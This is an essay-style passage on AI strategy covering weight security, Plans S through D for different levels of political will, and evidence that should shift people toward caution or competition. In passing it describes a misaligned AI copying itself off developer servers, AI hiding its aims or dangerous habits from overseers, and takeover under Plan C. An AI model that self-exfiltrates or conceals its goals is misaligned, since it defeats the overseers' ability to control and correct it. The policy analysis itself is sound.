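Security against theft is the best candidate for an action that helps under both frames. Theft can quickly eliminate a developer's lead, and the thief may deploy a system that its owner was still trying to make safe. Good security also makes it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself to computers outside the developer's control.

How much theft already occurs is uncertain. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. But a spy inside a company may learn a great deal without obtaining the weights. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories rely on distillation, which would be odd if they already had the models. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because China's intelligence services might have weights that they don't share with commercial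 laboratories.

Amodei wants the law to require strong security for weights, regular mock attacks, and cooperation with the government against the most capable attackers. The inconvenience would probably be a greater burden than the expense. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes a scenario in which data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. If a model's weights took up two terabytes, making the copy take twenty years would mean limiting outgoing data to about 3 kilobytes a second, or roughly 500 words of text. That might be enough for some research, but a data centre that serves the public sends out far more. Developers would have to separate research from public services or find another way to monitor outgoing data.

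Better security could also encourage haste. Greenblatt and Larsen observe that if China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods, the United States can slow down and lose little of its lead. Suppose that Chinese research on its own moves at half the full American speed, and that with theft China stays three months behind. After a year, the American lead would be as follows.

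| | Americans at full speed | Americans at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Theft continues | 3 months | 3 months |
| Theft stops | 9 months | 3 months |

Hurrying gains the Americans six months, but only once theft stops. Stopping theft leaves them no worse off, because they could still go at half speed and keep the three-month lead they had before, but it gives them a new reason to race. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether they would use the larger lead to be more cautious.

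Whether secrecy damages trust depends on what a company keeps secret. A rival has little reason to be alarmed when a company secures its weights, and may even be glad that terrorists can't steal them. Secrecy about research is more worrying, because outsiders can't distinguish a careful project from a reckless one. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR employee, describes how this affects independent evaluators. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, they had to justify in advance how each question related to misalignment, so they couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. Companies could also redact their answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss everything it had learned. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the managers if they know of any unlocked doors, without seeing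 the blueprints.

The remedy in the essay is to publish the research but protect the weights, even from the researchers. Scientists anywhere could then notice a dangerous practice, and competitors would have the knowledge and motive to report it. But the companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead. This openness is therefore attractive as part of a deal that binds both countries, but much less so to a country that expects to race. Giving auditors confidential access is a reasonable compromise until such a deal exists.

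### Plans for different levels of political will

An action's usefulness also depends on what governments and companies are willing to do. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt helped to write, recommends Plan A and describes four alternatives, which Mowshowitz lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The table arranges all five plans from the most political will to the least.

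| Plan | What happens | Who has to be willing | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Governments shut down development | All the main AI powers | As long as the halt lasts |
| A | The United States and China agree to slow down and verify it | Both governments | About ten years |
| B | The United States sabotages rival projects | The US government | Uncertain |
| C | A careful leader spends its lead on safety | The leading company, perhaps with government support | Less than the lead of 1 to 12 months |
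| D | Companies race to superintelligence | Only their safety teams | Almost none |

Under Plan A, the two governments would place roughly 98.5 per cent of AI chips in data centres that both could inspect. From the early 2030s they would raise a shared limit on AI capability, then pause in the mid-2030s at the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level would work on alignment under strict safeguards until people trusted AI enough to hand it some control, perhaps in 2040.

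The AI Futures Project rejects a much slower schedule, mainly because agreements break down. As Alexander notes, the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also cites an estimate that China could gain a decisive strategic advantage from the hidden 1.5 per cent of chips after somewhat more than a decade. Kokotajlo gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Even if it happened, he thinks the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent.

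Under Plan C, the leader keeps going until its AI can do both AI research and safety research. It then pauses to improve the AI's alignment, saving part of its lead so that the AI doesn't have to rush when it takes over the work. Greenblatt and Larsen would pause earlier if the lead were unusually large. Doubts about controlling the AI could be another reason to pause early, but they think accepting some of that risk is probably safer overall because it leaves more time to prepare the AI to take over the work. They admit that the most likely result of Plan C is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. Under Plan D, the company's leaders won't slow down at all, so the safety team has to do what it can while training continues.

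Alignment research and protecting model weights are useful in every plan except perhaps a complete shutdown, so they are good choices for someone who can't predict politics. Verification matters mostly for Plans S and A. Greenblatt thinks even a poor version of Plan A would achieve a lot if it included verification and very strong transparency, so work on these could help even without the full deal. Sabotage is the least robust choice, because it would probably make a later agreement impossible and could start a war. If an attempt at Plan A failed, Plan C would still be available, provided the United States had not used up its lead during the negotiations.

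### Waiting for evidence

A plan can also state in advance how it will change as evidence arrives. The model with m, r and v shows how much this could be worth. Suppose v is 0.5, and someone thinks the second and third rows of the first table are equally likely, so that racing carries a risk of either 2 or 60 per cent and caution halves that risk. On average, always racing is then worth about 0.66 and always being cautious about 0.68. Learning which row is correct before choosing would be worth about 0.75. That improvement is larger than the difference between the two fixed policies.

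In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests, because Amodei thought the dangers were still too unclear for detailed rules. By June 2026 he wanted compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, and he expected that stricter measures might follow. He fears that rules written too early will target the wrong risks. Anthropic has found that most of the effort of meeting its own safety requirements went into things that turned out to matter little.

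Decisive evidence may arrive too late or never. Kokotajlo points out that a capable misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needs to, so a government that waits for proof may get it only after it has lost control. A sensible plan therefore needs triggers that come before disaster, someone with the authority to act on them, and the means to slow down already in place. Without these, a government waiting for evidence would in effect keep racing in the meantime.

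Some events should move a reader towards caution:

- After a pause of several months, outside evaluators find far fewer failures in the same model. This would be direct evidence that time reduces the risk.
- Developers train a dangerous habit out of a model and later discover that it had only learned to hide it.
- Chinese progress slows soon after American companies slow down, which would mean that a unilateral pause costs less than its critics fear.
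- American and Chinese inspectors successfully check each other's largest data centres.

Others should move a reader towards competition:

- Alignment methods keep working over several generations of much more capable models, and outsiders confirm it.
- Beijing gives most of its new chips to one or two secret projects.
- China continues at full speed through a long American slowdown, or inspectors find a large data centre that it had hidden.
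- A government uses a lead in AI to coerce a country that could previously have resisted it.

Another incident like the attack on Hugging Face would raise estimates of the risk from misaligned AI but would not show whether going more slowly reduces that risk. Proof that China had stolen an American model would probably increase public support for racing. It should reduce that support until security improves, because a leader gains little from hurrying if its models keep getting stolen.
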